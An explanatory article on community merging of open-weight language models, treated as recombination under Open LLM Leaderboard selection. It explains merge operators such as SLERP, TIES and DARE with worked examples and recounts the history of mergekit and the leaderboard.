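# Community model merging as recombination under leaderboard selection

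## Open models as a population: fine-tuning, merging and selection

Model merging means computing a new neural network from the weights of two or more trained ones, without further training. From late 2023, hobbyists and small companies merged large numbers of openly published language models, often with a free tool called mergekit. They submitted the results to a public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and used models that scored well there in further merges. Gilestro (2026) notes in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that thousands of these hybrids now exist and that some have topped leaderboards. Repeated often enough, the practice starts to resemble breeding, because a new model can have several parents and its test score strongly influences whether it becomes a parent in turn.

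### Weights, benchmarks and leaderboards

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into a prediction, and training adjusts them to improve the predictions. Training a model from scratch on a very large body of text produces a base model, and this is the expensive step. Some organisations then keep the weights private and sell access, while others release the model with open weights, meaning that anyone may download, run and alter them.

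Someone who downloads a base model can train it further on a set of examples much smaller than the original training data, such as medical questions or polite conversation. The result is called a fine-tune, and its one parent is the model whose weights the training started from. A merge combines the weights of two or more parents, in the simplest case by averaging them. Fine-tunes and merges can both be uploaded and become parents themselves, and a chain of such descent is called a lineage.

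Most of this traffic passes through one website, Hugging Face, which hosted more than 2 million public models in 2025 by its own count (Hugging Face, 2026) and had passed 3 million by 2026 according to Gilestro. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) follows the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which requires detailed information about the training data as well as open weights. By that standard the site has become less open, with models that have available training data falling from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. This matters for merging because a developer who cannot get the data behind someone else's fine-tune cannot repeat that training on their own model, but can still download the weights and merge them.

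A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. A leaderboard ranks many models on the same benchmarks, typically by their average score. Here, fitness means the score people use to choose parent models, which in the merging community was mostly a benchmark average.

### Three conditions for evolution by selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, which can be used to test whether models "evolve" in more than a figurative sense. Individuals in the population must differ (variation). Those differences must lead them to survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction, or differential fitness). Fitness must also be heritable, so that parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who also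 contribute more. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the subject, though he goes on to offer reformulations. Lewontin adds that the scheme specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so inheritance can be cultural as well as genetic, and the conditions can apply to molecules or whole populations as well as to organisms.

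Models on Hugging Face vary because people train the same base model on different data, for different purposes and with different degrees of skill.

Differential reproduction is just as easy to find. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the recorded descent of models on the site. One of its examples is the family of Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, which had 147 members at the time of the snapshot. IBM's original had eighteen direct offspring, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantizations (copies with the weights rounded to lower precision so that they run on smaller machines). Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had offspring of their own, and one had far more than the other. Offspring are also unevenly distributed across the site as a whole. The fine-tuning records contain 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune,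 which yield almost 120 million pairs of siblings. If every parent had exactly ten fine-tunes, there would be only about 860,000 pairs, so a few parents must have a very large number of fine-tunes.

Whole model families also differ in how many derivatives they have. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report of August 2026 that counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 of Google's models. New Qwen derivatives were appearing at a rate of 180 to 210 a day. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba puts its own total above 300,000, so the figure depends heavily on what counts as a derivative. On either count, few other families come close to Qwen.

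This counts as selection even though unpopular models stay on the server indefinitely. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster than the other.

Heritability, the third condition, needs the most care. A fine-tune starts as an exact copy of its parent, and a short course of training leaves much of the parent's ability in place, so the two almost always resemble each other. But Lewontin's condition also requires that the offspring of much-used parents tend to be much used themselves, and changing fashions on Hugging Face make that less likely. According to Hugging Face, engagement with a model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Even a good fine-tune of last year's base model may go unused. A leaderboard partly offsets this, because a model's score on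 a fixed test doesn't fall when attention moves elsewhere. If high-scoring parents tend to have high-scoring offspring, and people choose parents by score, heritability holds for as long as they keep choosing that way.

So the conditions are met well enough, but the selection is artificial rather than natural. Gilestro points out that whoever runs a population of models also sets the criterion of success, and that selection will improve whatever the criterion measures. Nobody runs the population on Hugging Face as a whole, but the maintainers of a leaderboard choose its tests, and a community that builds new models from the highest-ranked ones has in effect adopted those tests as its goal.

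### Fine-tuning as mutation, merging as recombination

New variants enter a biological population through mutation, a change in one individual's genetic material. Recombination brings together changes from different parents in the same offspring, without creating new ones. Gilestro applies these ideas to models, comparing retraining from a single parent to asexual reproduction and merging to recombination.

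The half of the comparison that concerns fine-tuning is the weaker one. A mutation occurs without regard to whether it would help. Fine-tuning follows a training objective, a measure L of how badly the model does on the chosen examples, and each step moves the weights w in the direction that reduces it:

w → w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. Thousands of these steps add up to a change that someone wanted and worked to get. What the model learns also passes directly to its offspring. Gilestro compares this with Lamarck's theory that animals pass on characteristics acquired during life. Biologists rejected that theory, but it does describe how models inherit weights.

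Fine-tuning is directed towards lower error on the training examples, but fitness is a score on somebody else's benchmark. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model to write better fiction may raise or lower its arithmetic score without ever checking it. With respect to the leaderboard, such a change is nearly as undirected as a mutation. At the other extreme, a developer can pick training data that closely resembles the benchmark, which directs the variation towards a higher score before any selection takes place. Real fine-tunes lie anywhere between these extremes.

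Recombination has less of an advantage over one-parent descent in models than it does in biology. In an asexual population of microbes, useful mutations from two separate lineages cannot be combined, so one lineage gets both only if the other's mutation happens to occur in it too. With models, someone who has the data and computing power can deliberately take a model trained on mathematics and train it on code next. An argument for recombination borrowed from genetics has to take this difference into account.

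### Family resemblance in 1.86 million models

The largest body of evidence on how directed fine-tuning is in practice comes from a study by Laufer and colleagues, who collected the records of 1.86 million models from Hugging Face. Each model's record, called its metadata, gives its licence, the languages it supports, its task, the software behind it and a list of tags. One type of tag names the model that a fine-tune started from. The researchers followed those tags from child to parent to build family trees, some of them running to nearly 40 generations.

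They then treated the metadata as a stand-in for DNA and measured how alike two models' records were. Each record becomes a vector v that lists how often each term appears in it, with extra weight for terms that are rare across the site, and the similarity of models i and j is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

sim(i, j) = vᵢ · vⱼ / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖)

The value is 0 when two records share no terms and 1 when their terms occur in the same proportions. Laufer and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other similarity measures, then applied all three to the model cards, the free-text descriptions that about two-thirds of models have. All six analyses gave broadly the same results.

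As expected, members of one family resembled each other far more than random pairs did, but siblings also resembled each other more than either resembled their parent. Under random mutation, siblings should be less alike than parent and child. If each trait changes with probability μ in each fine-tune, a child matches its parent on that trait with probability 1 − μ. Two siblings match if neither changed, which has probability (1 − μ)², or if both changed to the same new value, which happens very rarely when changes are random.

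Laufer and colleagues infer that change on Hugging Face is both fast and directed, and some algebra shows why both are needed for siblings to match each other more often than they match their parent. If a trait changes with probability μ, a child matches its parent with probability 1 − μ. Even if every change leads to the same new value, two siblings match with probability (1 − μ)² + μ², which exceeds 1 − μ only when μ is greater than one half. Licences changed in 14.98% of recorded inheritances, so a child shares its parent's licence about 85% of the time, but two siblings would share one at most about 75% of the time. The task label changed in 23% of cases, which is also too slow. The sibling effect must come from parts of the record that change in most offspring, or from particular families in which nearly all the offspring change alike.

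Some of that may be an artefact of record-keeping. Siblings always carry the same tag naming their common parent, and the parent lacks that tag. If the comparison included the tag, that alone would make siblings look more alike. Automation probably contributes too. About 30% of derivative models have cards containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", and the researchers suspect that fine-tuning software writes that text. People who use the same training script will publish similar-looking records even if their models have different abilities.

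Single traits give better evidence of directional change. When licences change, they mostly move from restrictive terms to permissive ones, and one fixed ordering of the twenty most common licences accounts for 84% of the changes. Google's Gemma licence, for example, rules out certain uses, such as making pornography. When an offspring drops its parent's Gemma licence, the new label is most often Apache or MIT, which have no such restrictions. Language support also narrows over the generations, above all towards English. Pressures of some kind clearly act on all these lineages at once. But a licence can change without any change to the weights, and a model that loses its "French" tag may still answer well in French. The study measures what people write about their models, and leaves open how closely changes in the networks match changes in those descriptions.

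Laufer and colleagues also left merges out of the similarity analysis, because a family in which a model can have two parents is no longer a tree and because merges are considerably rarer than other derivatives. They liken merging to sexual reproduction and leave its study to others. Merged models also account for a small share of downloads, which Longpre and colleagues put at 3.8% in 2023, 1.4% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025. Those shares are based on all models on the site, including image generators and speech models, so they are a poor guide to how common merging was among the mid-sized chat models that crowded the leaderboard.

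The study describes the models with a single parent, but this has some bearing on merging because recombination can only bring together changes that differ. If separate developers fine-tune the same base model in similar ways, merging two of the resulting models gains little. If one developer has improved the model's arithmetic and another its ability to follow instructions, a merge might produce a model with both improvements, without anyone having to obtain either set of training data. Metadata cannot show which case was usual. It is an open question whether the same selection on the same public scores would have produced different models if each could have had only one parent.

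## How merging combines the weights of several models

A merge can combine the improvements of two parents only if the merged weights still work as a language model. Merged weights from unrelated networks usually don't, because each weight is useful only alongside the others it was trained with. Merging works as well as it does because the parents are nearly always fine-tunes of the same base model.

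### Why averaged weights still work

Suppose two trained models have weights W₁ and W₂. Mixing them in every possible proportion traces a straight line from one to the other:

W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1

The midpoint, α = ½, is the plain average. If every model on this line does about as well as the two at its ends, the pair is linearly mode connected. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measure any failure by the height of the error barrier, where E is a model's error rate:

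barrier = max E(W(α)) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

They count a barrier below 2% as no barrier at all.

Their experiments used image classifiers. They copied a network, trained the two copies on the same data in different random orders, and tested mixtures of their weights. When the copies separated before any training, the error of the mixtures rose to the level of random guessing in every network but the smallest. Separating them later prevented this rise in error. For ResNet-20, a small network, 3% of the way through training was late enough, and for the larger ResNet-50 it was 20%. Copies that separate late also have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result, so the researchers repeated the test on two networks with a full course of training after the split. The results were the same.

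Two networks that start from identical random weights can still end up too different for their average to work well, but a period of shared training prevents this. Fine-tunes of one base model share all of its pretraining. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports that models trained from the same pretrained weights end up close together in a single low-loss region, and that models trained from random weights do not. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls shared pretraining the most important factor behind this kind of connection in language models. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives the same explanation but adds that shared pretraining doesn't guarantee that every pair of fine-tunes can be merged safely.

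According to *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), fine-tunes of one pretrained model on language tasks can settle into a few basins rather than one, and models in different basins tend to generalise differently to unfamiliar data. Two hobbyists could thus train the same base model for the same task and get fine-tunes whose average performs badly.

The amount of further training also matters. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared base models with their chat versions. The average change in the weights ranged from 0.6% of their original size in Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 15.6% in Llama-3.2-1B. In four model families, the loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces, showed no barrier between the base model and the chat version. But Qwen2.5 also has Coder and Math versions, which had much heavier training on code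 or mathematics. Between these versions and the base model, the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats. A rise of 6.7 nats cuts the typical probability given to the correct next word-piece by a factor of about 800.

That figure probably overstates the barrier. The loss was highest at the base end of the path, where an intact base model should perform well. Wang interpolated the stacked blocks that make up most of the network but apparently kept the derivative's input and output layers, so some of the loss may come from the mismatch between them. Wang also tested paths between a base model and its derivative, whereas most merges join two derivatives.

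*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) tests pairs of models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that restricts how the weights can change. The loss barrier between them grew with training time but stayed below 0.35 even for heavily overfitted models. The paper's explanation is that LoRA's restriction keeps the fine-tunes inside the base model's basin.

Independently trained networks have a further problem, which is that their internal parts come in no fixed order. Part of each layer in a language model computes something like f(x) = φ(xU)V, where U turns the input x into the activity of several thousand hidden units, φ is a simple function applied to each unit, and V turns that activity into an output. If P is a matrix that reorders the units, then

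φ(xUP)PᵀV = φ(xU)V

and the reordered network behaves exactly as before. Say one network has a unit for dates in position 1 and a unit for names in position 2, and another network has them the other way round. Averaging position by position produces two units that both respond to a muddle of dates and names. Wang shuffled the hidden units in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B and found its outputs unchanged apart from rounding error. The cosine similarity between the shuffled part and its counterpart in the chat version, however, fell from about 1 to 0.002.

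The units of one model must be reordered to match the other's before averaging. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, did this for independently trained ResNets on a small image dataset and removed the barrier entirely, though they also describe a case in which reordering cannot succeed. Language models allow many more equivalent rearrangements. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, use gradient descent to adjust both parents and make the path between them as flat as possible. They report almost no barrier for models of 160 million parameters and small barriers for models with billions. This method requires data and an optimisation run, whereas merging appealed to hobbyists partly because it needed neither. Community merges mostly stayed within one base model's family, where the units are already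 in the same order.

### Linear averaging, task arithmetic and SLERP

The rule that computes the offspring's weights from the parents' is called a merge operator. Most operators are easiest to follow through the task vector, δ = θ − θ_base, which is a model's weights θ minus those of its base model and so contains everything that fine-tuning changed. Take a base model with only four weights and two fine-tunes, A and B:

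δA = (0.8, 0, −0.1, 0.4)

δB = (0, 0.6, 0.1, −0.6)

Only A changed the first weight, and only B changed the second. Both changed the third slightly, in opposite directions, and their changes to the fourth differ greatly.

Linear averaging adds the parents' weights in chosen proportions wᵢ:

θ = Σ wᵢθᵢ / Σ wᵢ

With equal proportions, the merged task vector is (0.4, 0.3, 0, −0.1). A change found in only one parent is halved, and averaging n parents would shrink it to 1/n of its size. Changes that all the parents share keep their full size. This helps explain why averaging works well for fine-tunes meant for the same job, a combination known as a model soup. *Model soups* (2022) reports that a soup often does better than the fine-tune with the best validation score. A soup also takes no more compute to run than one model, whereas running every parent on each question would multiply the compute.

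Task arithmetic adds the task vectors to the base model instead:

θ = θ_base + λ Σ wᵢδᵢ

Here λ is an overall scale. With λ and both wᵢ set to 1, the example gives (0.8, 0.6, 0, −0.2), so a change made by only one parent keeps its full size. But changes the parents share are counted twice. If A and B had each raised some weight by 0.5, the offspring's would rise by 1.0, more than in either parent. Lower values of λ or the wᵢ reduce this danger, but when λ is 1 and the wᵢ add up to 1, task arithmetic is the same as linear averaging. Task arithmetic also doesn't resolve the conflict over the fourth weight, where the sum of −0.2 is smaller than B's change and in the opposite direction to A's.

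SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, treats the parents' weights as arrows and moves along the arc between their tips rather than the straight line:

θ = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ₂

Ω is the angle between the arrows, and t runs from 0 (all first parent) to 1 (all second). The formula takes only two parents, so merging more requires several stages. Hugging Face's *Merge Large Language Models with mergekit*, a tutorial from early 2024, recommends SLERP because a straight-line average can shorten the arrow and so shrink the weights. For instance, the average of two equally long arrows at right angles is only 71% as long as either one.

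The weights of models fine-tuned from the same base point in nearly the same direction. In all eight of Wang's pairs, the cosine between the base and chat versions was about 0.99 or higher. At a cosine of 0.99, the straight-line average is only 0.25% too short, and SLERP at t = ½ only restores the missing length. According to its documentation, the SLERP implementation in PaddlePaddle, a machine-learning framework, switches to linear interpolation above a cosine of 0.9995. In the example, SLERP therefore gives nearly the same result as averaging, and changes made in only one parent shrink by half.

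Task vectors can point in very different directions even when the models' full weights are nearly parallel, so SLERP has a larger effect when applied to task vectors. In the example, the angle between δA and δB is about 109 degrees. SLERP at the midpoint then gives roughly (0.69, 0.52, 0, −0.17), which keeps 86% of each change that only one parent made. Newer versions of mergekit offer SLERP on task vectors as an option.

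### TIES and DARE

Two other operators try to keep what each parent learned without letting the parents interfere with each other. TIES (from "trim, elect sign and merge") works in three steps. First, it trims each task vector, keeping only a chosen fraction of the entries, the density, and setting the smallest to zero. In the example a density of 0.5 keeps two entries per parent:

trimmed δA = (0.8, 0, 0, 0.4)

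trimmed δB = (0, 0.6, 0, −0.6)

Next, it elects a sign for each position by adding up the trimmed entries. The first two positions come out positive. The fourth is negative, because B's −0.6 outweighs A's +0.4. Finally, TIES averages only those nonzero entries p that agree with the elected sign, a step that Machine Learning at Scale (2025) writes as

δ_merged[p] = mean of δᵢ[p] over the parents i whose sign at p matches the elected one

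TIES adds the result, (0.8, 0.6, 0, −0.6), to the base model's weights, optionally after multiplying it by a scale λ. Leaving zeros out of the average protects changes made by only one parent. If A's 0.8 were averaged with B's zero, it would drop to 0.4 as before. For the fourth weight, where the parents conflict, TIES keeps B's change in full and discards A's. The trimming step discards small changes, so it could remove a skill that depends on many slight adjustments, even if no other parent had changed the weights involved.

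DARE ("drop and rescale") thins out the task vectors at random, regardless of size. It sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p to compensate. *LLM Model Merging and Weight-Space Composition* writes the rule as

δ′ = m ⊙ δ / (1 − p)

where m is a random string of zeros and ones and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. On average δ′ equals δ. With p = 0.5, one possible draw keeps A's first and third entries and B's second and fourth:

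δA′ = (1.6, 0, −0.2, 0)

δB′ = (0, 1.2, 0, −1.2)

Averaging these gives (0.8, 0.6, −0.1, −0.6). Another draw could have dropped A's 0.8. With only four weights, the result depends heavily on chance, but a real layer adds up thousands of contributions, so the gains and losses largely cancel in its output. Dropping entries also makes collisions rarer. At p = 0.9, both parents' changes to the same weight are kept only 1% of the time. People can combine the thinned vectors by simple addition or with the sign election from TIES, in which case the method is called DARE-TIES.

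If preserving one-parent changes were all that mattered, TIES should beat averaging. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, tried four operators on one pair of parents: Meditron-7B, a medical model, and the chat version of Llama 2, both descended from the same base. They tested the results on three medical and three general benchmarks. The averages over all six are:

| Model | Average score |
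|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat (parent) | 48.5 |
| Meditron (parent) | 43.6 |
| Linear average | 50.9 |
| SLERP | 50.9 |
| TIES | 49.2 |
| DARE-TIES | 45.8 |

Linear averaging and SLERP scored within half a point of each other on every benchmark, as expected from the geometry of closely related parents. Both scored higher than either parent and higher than merges made with operators designed to prevent interference. DARE-TIES did worse than the chat parent. It also scored 36.4 on questions from the US medical licensing exam, below Meditron's 38.4, although the paper states that every merge beat Meditron on the medical tests.

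One pair of parents with a single result per operator isn't enough to rank the operators, and different densities might have reversed the order here. Still, the plain average worked even though Meditron had gone through extensive further pretraining on medical text, the kind of training that kept Qwen's Coder and Math versions from merging successfully with their base model in Wang's test. Heavy further training evidently doesn't always prevent merging.

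### Stacking layers

The passthrough method copies whole layers from the parent models and stacks them into a deeper model, with no arithmetic on the weights. The community calls the result a frankenmerge. The method's only real setting is the list of layers to take. The example in the Hugging Face tutorial stacks the last eight layers of one model after all 32 layers of another, 7-billion-parameter model, giving 40 layers and 8.99 billion parameters. Goliath-120b, a well-known frankenmerge, came from two 70-billion-parameter fine-tunes of Llama 2.

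It may seem surprising that such a model produces sensible text at all, since the added layers receive input they never saw in training. One reason is probably that a layer doesn't replace its input but adds a correction to it:

x_next = x + F(x)

The data therefore keeps roughly the same format from layer to layer, and a redundant layer may do limited harm. The tutorial still calls the technique very experimental. Stacking was only the first step in building SOLAR-10.7B, another well-known model.

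If A and B in the running example were layers, passthrough would leave both task vectors intact, one after the other. Changes found in only one parent are neither diluted nor combined. The offspring is larger and slower than its parents, and passthrough can't be repeated over many generations the way averaging can, because the models would keep growing.

### mergekit

Most community merges came out of mergekit, a program that implements all of these operators. The user writes a recipe in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. This one would apply TIES to the two fine-tunes in the example:

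```yaml
merge_method: ties
base_model: shared-base
models:
  - model: parent-A
    parameters: {density: 0.5, weight: 1.0}
  - model: parent-B
    parameters: {density: 0.5, weight: 1.0}
```

The `weight` entries are the proportions wᵢ. Users can also vary a setting between layers or between parts of a layer. Anyone with the recipe can repeat the merge or change one line and try again. According to its documentation, Arcee AI's *mergekit* also writes a basic description page for the new model, ready to upload to Hugging Face with the weights.

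The program's other attraction was that it ran on ordinary computers. Two parents with 7 billion parameters each take up about 28 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, more than most home graphics cards can hold. But most operators treat each tensor (a block of weights, such as the matrix U above) separately. As Goddard and colleagues describe, mergekit loads only the tensors it needs for the current operation, computes the result and clears them from memory, ordering the operations to keep memory use as low as possible. A laptop without a GPU is enough, and according to the tutorial, a merge of two 7-billion-parameter models takes about ten minutes. One of the parents in the tutorial's merge was itself the product of earlier merges, so a home user could add another generation in an afternoon.

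Charles Goddard, an engineer who had worked for NASA and Apple, wrote mergekit. According to MacCarthy (2024), in *Arcee AI + mergekit*, Goddard had been reading research papers on merging and found that their code was not readily available. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* index dates the project to 21 August 2023. In January 2024 Goddard joined Arcee AI, a company that builds specialised language models, and brought mergekit with him. McQuade and Goddard (2024), in *Arcee AI and mergekit unite*, promised that all its functions would remain open source.

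That promise lasted about a year. In *Meet MergeKit v0.1*, Goddard and Atkins (2025) announced support for many more kinds of model and a new licence that required large companies to negotiate terms for commercial use. At least one developer responded by starting a separate version, *mergekitty*, from the last code under the old licence. Arcee restored the original open-source licence in October 2025. In *Mergekit Returns To Its Roots*, Atkins (2025) conceded that the custom terms had slowed adoption, even among people they didn't affect.

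Arcee still maintains mergekit, but the rush of interest that accompanied the first wave of merges is over. By late October 2026 the project had more than 7,400 stars on GitHub and a release only days old. Its documentation listed fifteen methods or groups of methods, many of them refinements of task arithmetic, and tools for multi-stage merges and automated searches over recipes. However, users had opened only 9 of its 316 issues (bug reports and requests) in the previous year.

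### How merging differs from genetic crossover

The comparison between merging and biological recombination has a weak point, which is how each treats a trait that only one parent has. When an animal or plant makes an egg or sperm cell, matching chromosomes exchange stretches of DNA, a process called crossover. For each gene, the cell receives one of the two available versions, complete. In the notation of the example, crossover chooses an m for each position, either 0 or 1, and gives

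δ = m ⊙ δA + (1 − m) ⊙ δB

One possible result is (0.8, 0.6, −0.1, −0.6), with the first and third entries from A and the others from B. Another draw could take neither useful change and leave zeros in the first two positions. If the positions are inherited independently, a quarter of the offspring get both changes and a quarter get neither. Linear averaging always passes on half of each change. The average amount inherited is the same, but only crossover produces offspring with both changes in full.

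Other operators come closer to the genetic pattern. DARE with p = 0.5 and equal averaging transmits a one-parent change either whole or not at all, as crossover does, although it can also keep or drop both parents' changes at the same position. TIES does better than crossover on large changes because it always passes them on from both parents, except where they conflict, in which case it keeps the stronger side instead of a random one. Even SLERP can behave like crossover in places. One recipe in the tutorial varies t through the network. The first layer takes its attention weights, which control how the model relates words to one another, entirely from one parent and its feed-forward weights entirely from the other. The last layer reverses this, and the layers in between are blends.

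A weight passed on intact is still not equivalent to a gene, because a gene does something identifiable, while fine-tuning spreads its effects over the whole network. When Wang compared Llama-3.1-8B with its chat version, all 291 tensors differed. A merging operator can therefore pass on thousands of individual changes at full strength and still lose the skill they produced together. But halving a whole task vector needn't halve the skill, since a model may answer correctly with a weaker version of the change.

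Merging also produces less variety than crossover does from the same parents. Crossover is random, so siblings differ, and selection can act on those differences. Apart from DARE, the operators described here always produce the same offspring from the same parents and settings, so any variety has to come from people changing the recipe. The Hugging Face tutorial called SLERP the most popular method in early 2024, and at its simplest setting SLERP blends two parents equally. Many of the merges that reached the leaderboard in its busiest period therefore probably carried their parents' separate improvements at about half strength.

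## The Open LLM Leaderboard as a selection process

A merge has descendants only if somebody picks it as a parent. From late 2023 to early 2025, many people chose parents by looking at the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* traces the leaderboard to one of the company's research teams, which tried to reproduce the scores that developers published for their models and found this nearly impossible. Developers gave scores without runnable code and often used the test set-up that suited their own model best. So the team began asking every model the same questions in the same order. Latent Space's *benchmarks 201* dates the launch to summer 2023. Within a year, more than 2 million people had visited the leaderboard.

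### From submission to parent

Selection began before any test, when hobbyists chose which merges to submit. A small merge takes minutes to make, so one person could produce many variants from the same parents. Some people submitted a whole batch with hardly any selection. In ajibawa-2023's *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, a discussion on the leaderboard's forum, one regular tester complained that contributors were releasing versions 1, 2 and 3 of a model within days of each other to gain a fraction of a point. Submitting cost them little, because Hugging Face ran the tests on spare capacity in its own research cluster. The queue was first come, first served, so a model didn't need to look promising to get a score.

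Each model then went through the Evaluation Harness, a program from the research group EleutherAI that puts benchmark questions to a model and marks the answers. There were six benchmarks. ARC consists of school science questions. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible ending to a short description, and Winogrande asks what a pronoun refers to. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from law to physics, and GSM8K sets arithmetic word problems. TruthfulQA asks questions to which a popular misconception offers a tempting wrong answer. The leaderboard ranked models by the plain average of the six scores:

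F = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

Six extra points on any one benchmark raised F by one point, so a model could climb the leaderboard by improving a lot on just one test. Abilities outside the six tests, such as telling a good story, had no effect on its rank.

Visitors then chose which of the ranked models to try, so a high rank brought a model attention. One participant in the same discussion thought the underlying problem was that Hugging Face offered no good way to discover new models, so people used the leaderboard instead.

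Finally, the person making the next merge chose its parents. Most merge operators need parents from the same base model, so someone working with Mistral-7B could not use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, however high it ranked. A model's rank among models with the same base therefore mattered more than its overall rank. In effect, the leaderboard held several separate breeding populations that were ranked by the same benchmarks but could not exchange weights.

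### How many of the top models were merges

Merges' reputation for flooding the leaderboard was fair for small models, which hobbyists could merge on a home computer, but wrong for the top of the table as a whole. In the best-known count, Goddard and colleagues found that on 15 March 2024 merges made up 20% of the top 50 models and 34% of the top 100, which works out to 10 of the first 50 places and 24 of the next 50. Merges ranked first among models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and third among those with 13 billion.

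These percentages also need to be compared with the share of merges among all submitted models. If a third of all submitted models were merges, then 34% of the top 100 is about what we would expect by chance, and the figure is not evidence either way on whether merging raises scores.

The count also depends on people labelling their models correctly. In December 2023 ajibawa-2023 asked for a separate leaderboard for merges, arguing that people who had put real effort into a fine-tune would soon find it ranked below someone else's merge of it. The maintainers declined because some merges were good models in their own right, but they agreed that a label would help. A Hugging Face employee began adding a "merge" tag to models, and the leaderboard gained an option to show which entries had it. For models he didn't get to, the system relied on uploaders to add the tag in good faith. Others in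 the discussion doubted that this would work, since many uploaders barely wrote a description.

Later the maintainers went further and hid tagged merges by default. In gate369's *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, a user who merged models, and whose models had reached first place several times, objected that the default view treated merges like deleted models and models flagged for violations. The maintainers answered that they could no longer tell what many merges contained. Some were merges of merges of deleted models, and test questions could easily have entered them without anyone noticing. The maintainers had also seen that after several rounds of merging and fine-tuning, models with high scores often did not perform well in use.

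Hiding merges meant fewer people saw them, but it probably did little to stop people from merging them further, since anyone looking for parent models could turn the filter off. It also gave uploaders a reason not to use the tag. On the leaderboard's second version, fblgit reported in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* that some models in the top 50 had been submitted as non-merged although their descriptions said they were merges. The maintainers asked for examples and offered to flag the models.

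Even with honest labels, a merge that someone has trained further is hard to classify. By late 2023, people were already commonly merging models and then applying DPO, a form of fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers. The last step makes the result a fine-tune, but it still carries changes from several parents. Counting only models labelled as merges leaves out these models, and so understates how many entries had recombination in their ancestry.

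The second version of the leaderboard recorded more about descent. Hugging Face published its results as a table of 4,576 entries, with fields for whether a model is a merge, its base model and its generation, which ranges from 0 to 10. These fields record descent poorly, which makes it hard to tell how common merges were or how many steps lay behind each one. A copy of the table on Hugging Face lists two models called T-VisStar, both marked as merges, but classes one as a chat model and the other as a domain-specific fine-tune. Both have generation 0, as if they had no parents, and their scores are identical to the last decimal, so they are probably the same model entered twice. Another merge has generation 1, and its base model is given as its own name followed by "(Merge)". The base model field holds only one name, so the entry doesn't identify the model's actual parents.

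*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) traces the ancestry of models on the leaderboard's second version using two other sources, the tags in each model's description and the recipe files that some merges include. Its counts provide the baseline that the 2024 figures lack, although they cover a later period and different tests.

| Models counted | Merges | Share |
|---|---|---|
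| Top 50, March 2024 | 10 | 20% |
| Top 100, March 2024 | 34 | 34% |
| Second version, models with some lineage data | 827 of 2,934 | 28% |
| Second version, family of Qwen2.5-7B | 81 of 143 | 57% |

Of the 2,934 models, 966 were fine-tunes. Another 1,141 were base models or models whose ancestry the researchers couldn't establish, so some may also be merges. If merges had a similar share of submissions in March 2024, they were only slightly over-represented in the top 100 and were under-represented in the top 50. But in one popular family of small models, merges outnumbered fine-tunes by 81 to 62.

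Merges were also far more common on the leaderboard than in ordinary use. They made up at least 28% of the entries that Tamura and colleagues studied, compared with 1.3% of all Hugging Face downloads in 2025, as reported by Longpre and colleagues. The comparison is rough, but such a wide gap suggests that people made many merges mainly to see how they would rank.

### AutoMerger

Maxime Labonne automated part of this loop with a program called AutoMerger. According to kosti's *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, the program drew two models at random from the top 20 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. It merged them with either SLERP (probability 0.4) or DARE-TIES (probability 0.6), using fixed settings for each operator. Breeders would call this truncation selection, because only models above the cut-off can become parents, and they all have the same chance.

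The top 20 must have covered a single size class, since the most-used parents were 7-billion-parameter models. Twenty models can form only 190 pairs, so apart from the randomness in DARE, anything new had to come from changes in the top 20.

AutoMerger's offspring were scored on a different leaderboard, Yet Another LLM Leaderboard, which used TruthfulQA and three collections of tests: GPT4All (which includes HellaSwag and Winogrande), BigBench, and AGIEval (which draws on law exams and mathematics tests). From this leaderboard, kosti collected the results of 110 offspring, 61 made with SLERP and 49 with DARE-TIES. The two operators performed similarly. DARE-TIES had slightly more poor results, and SLERP had somewhat more very good ones, though not on every test.

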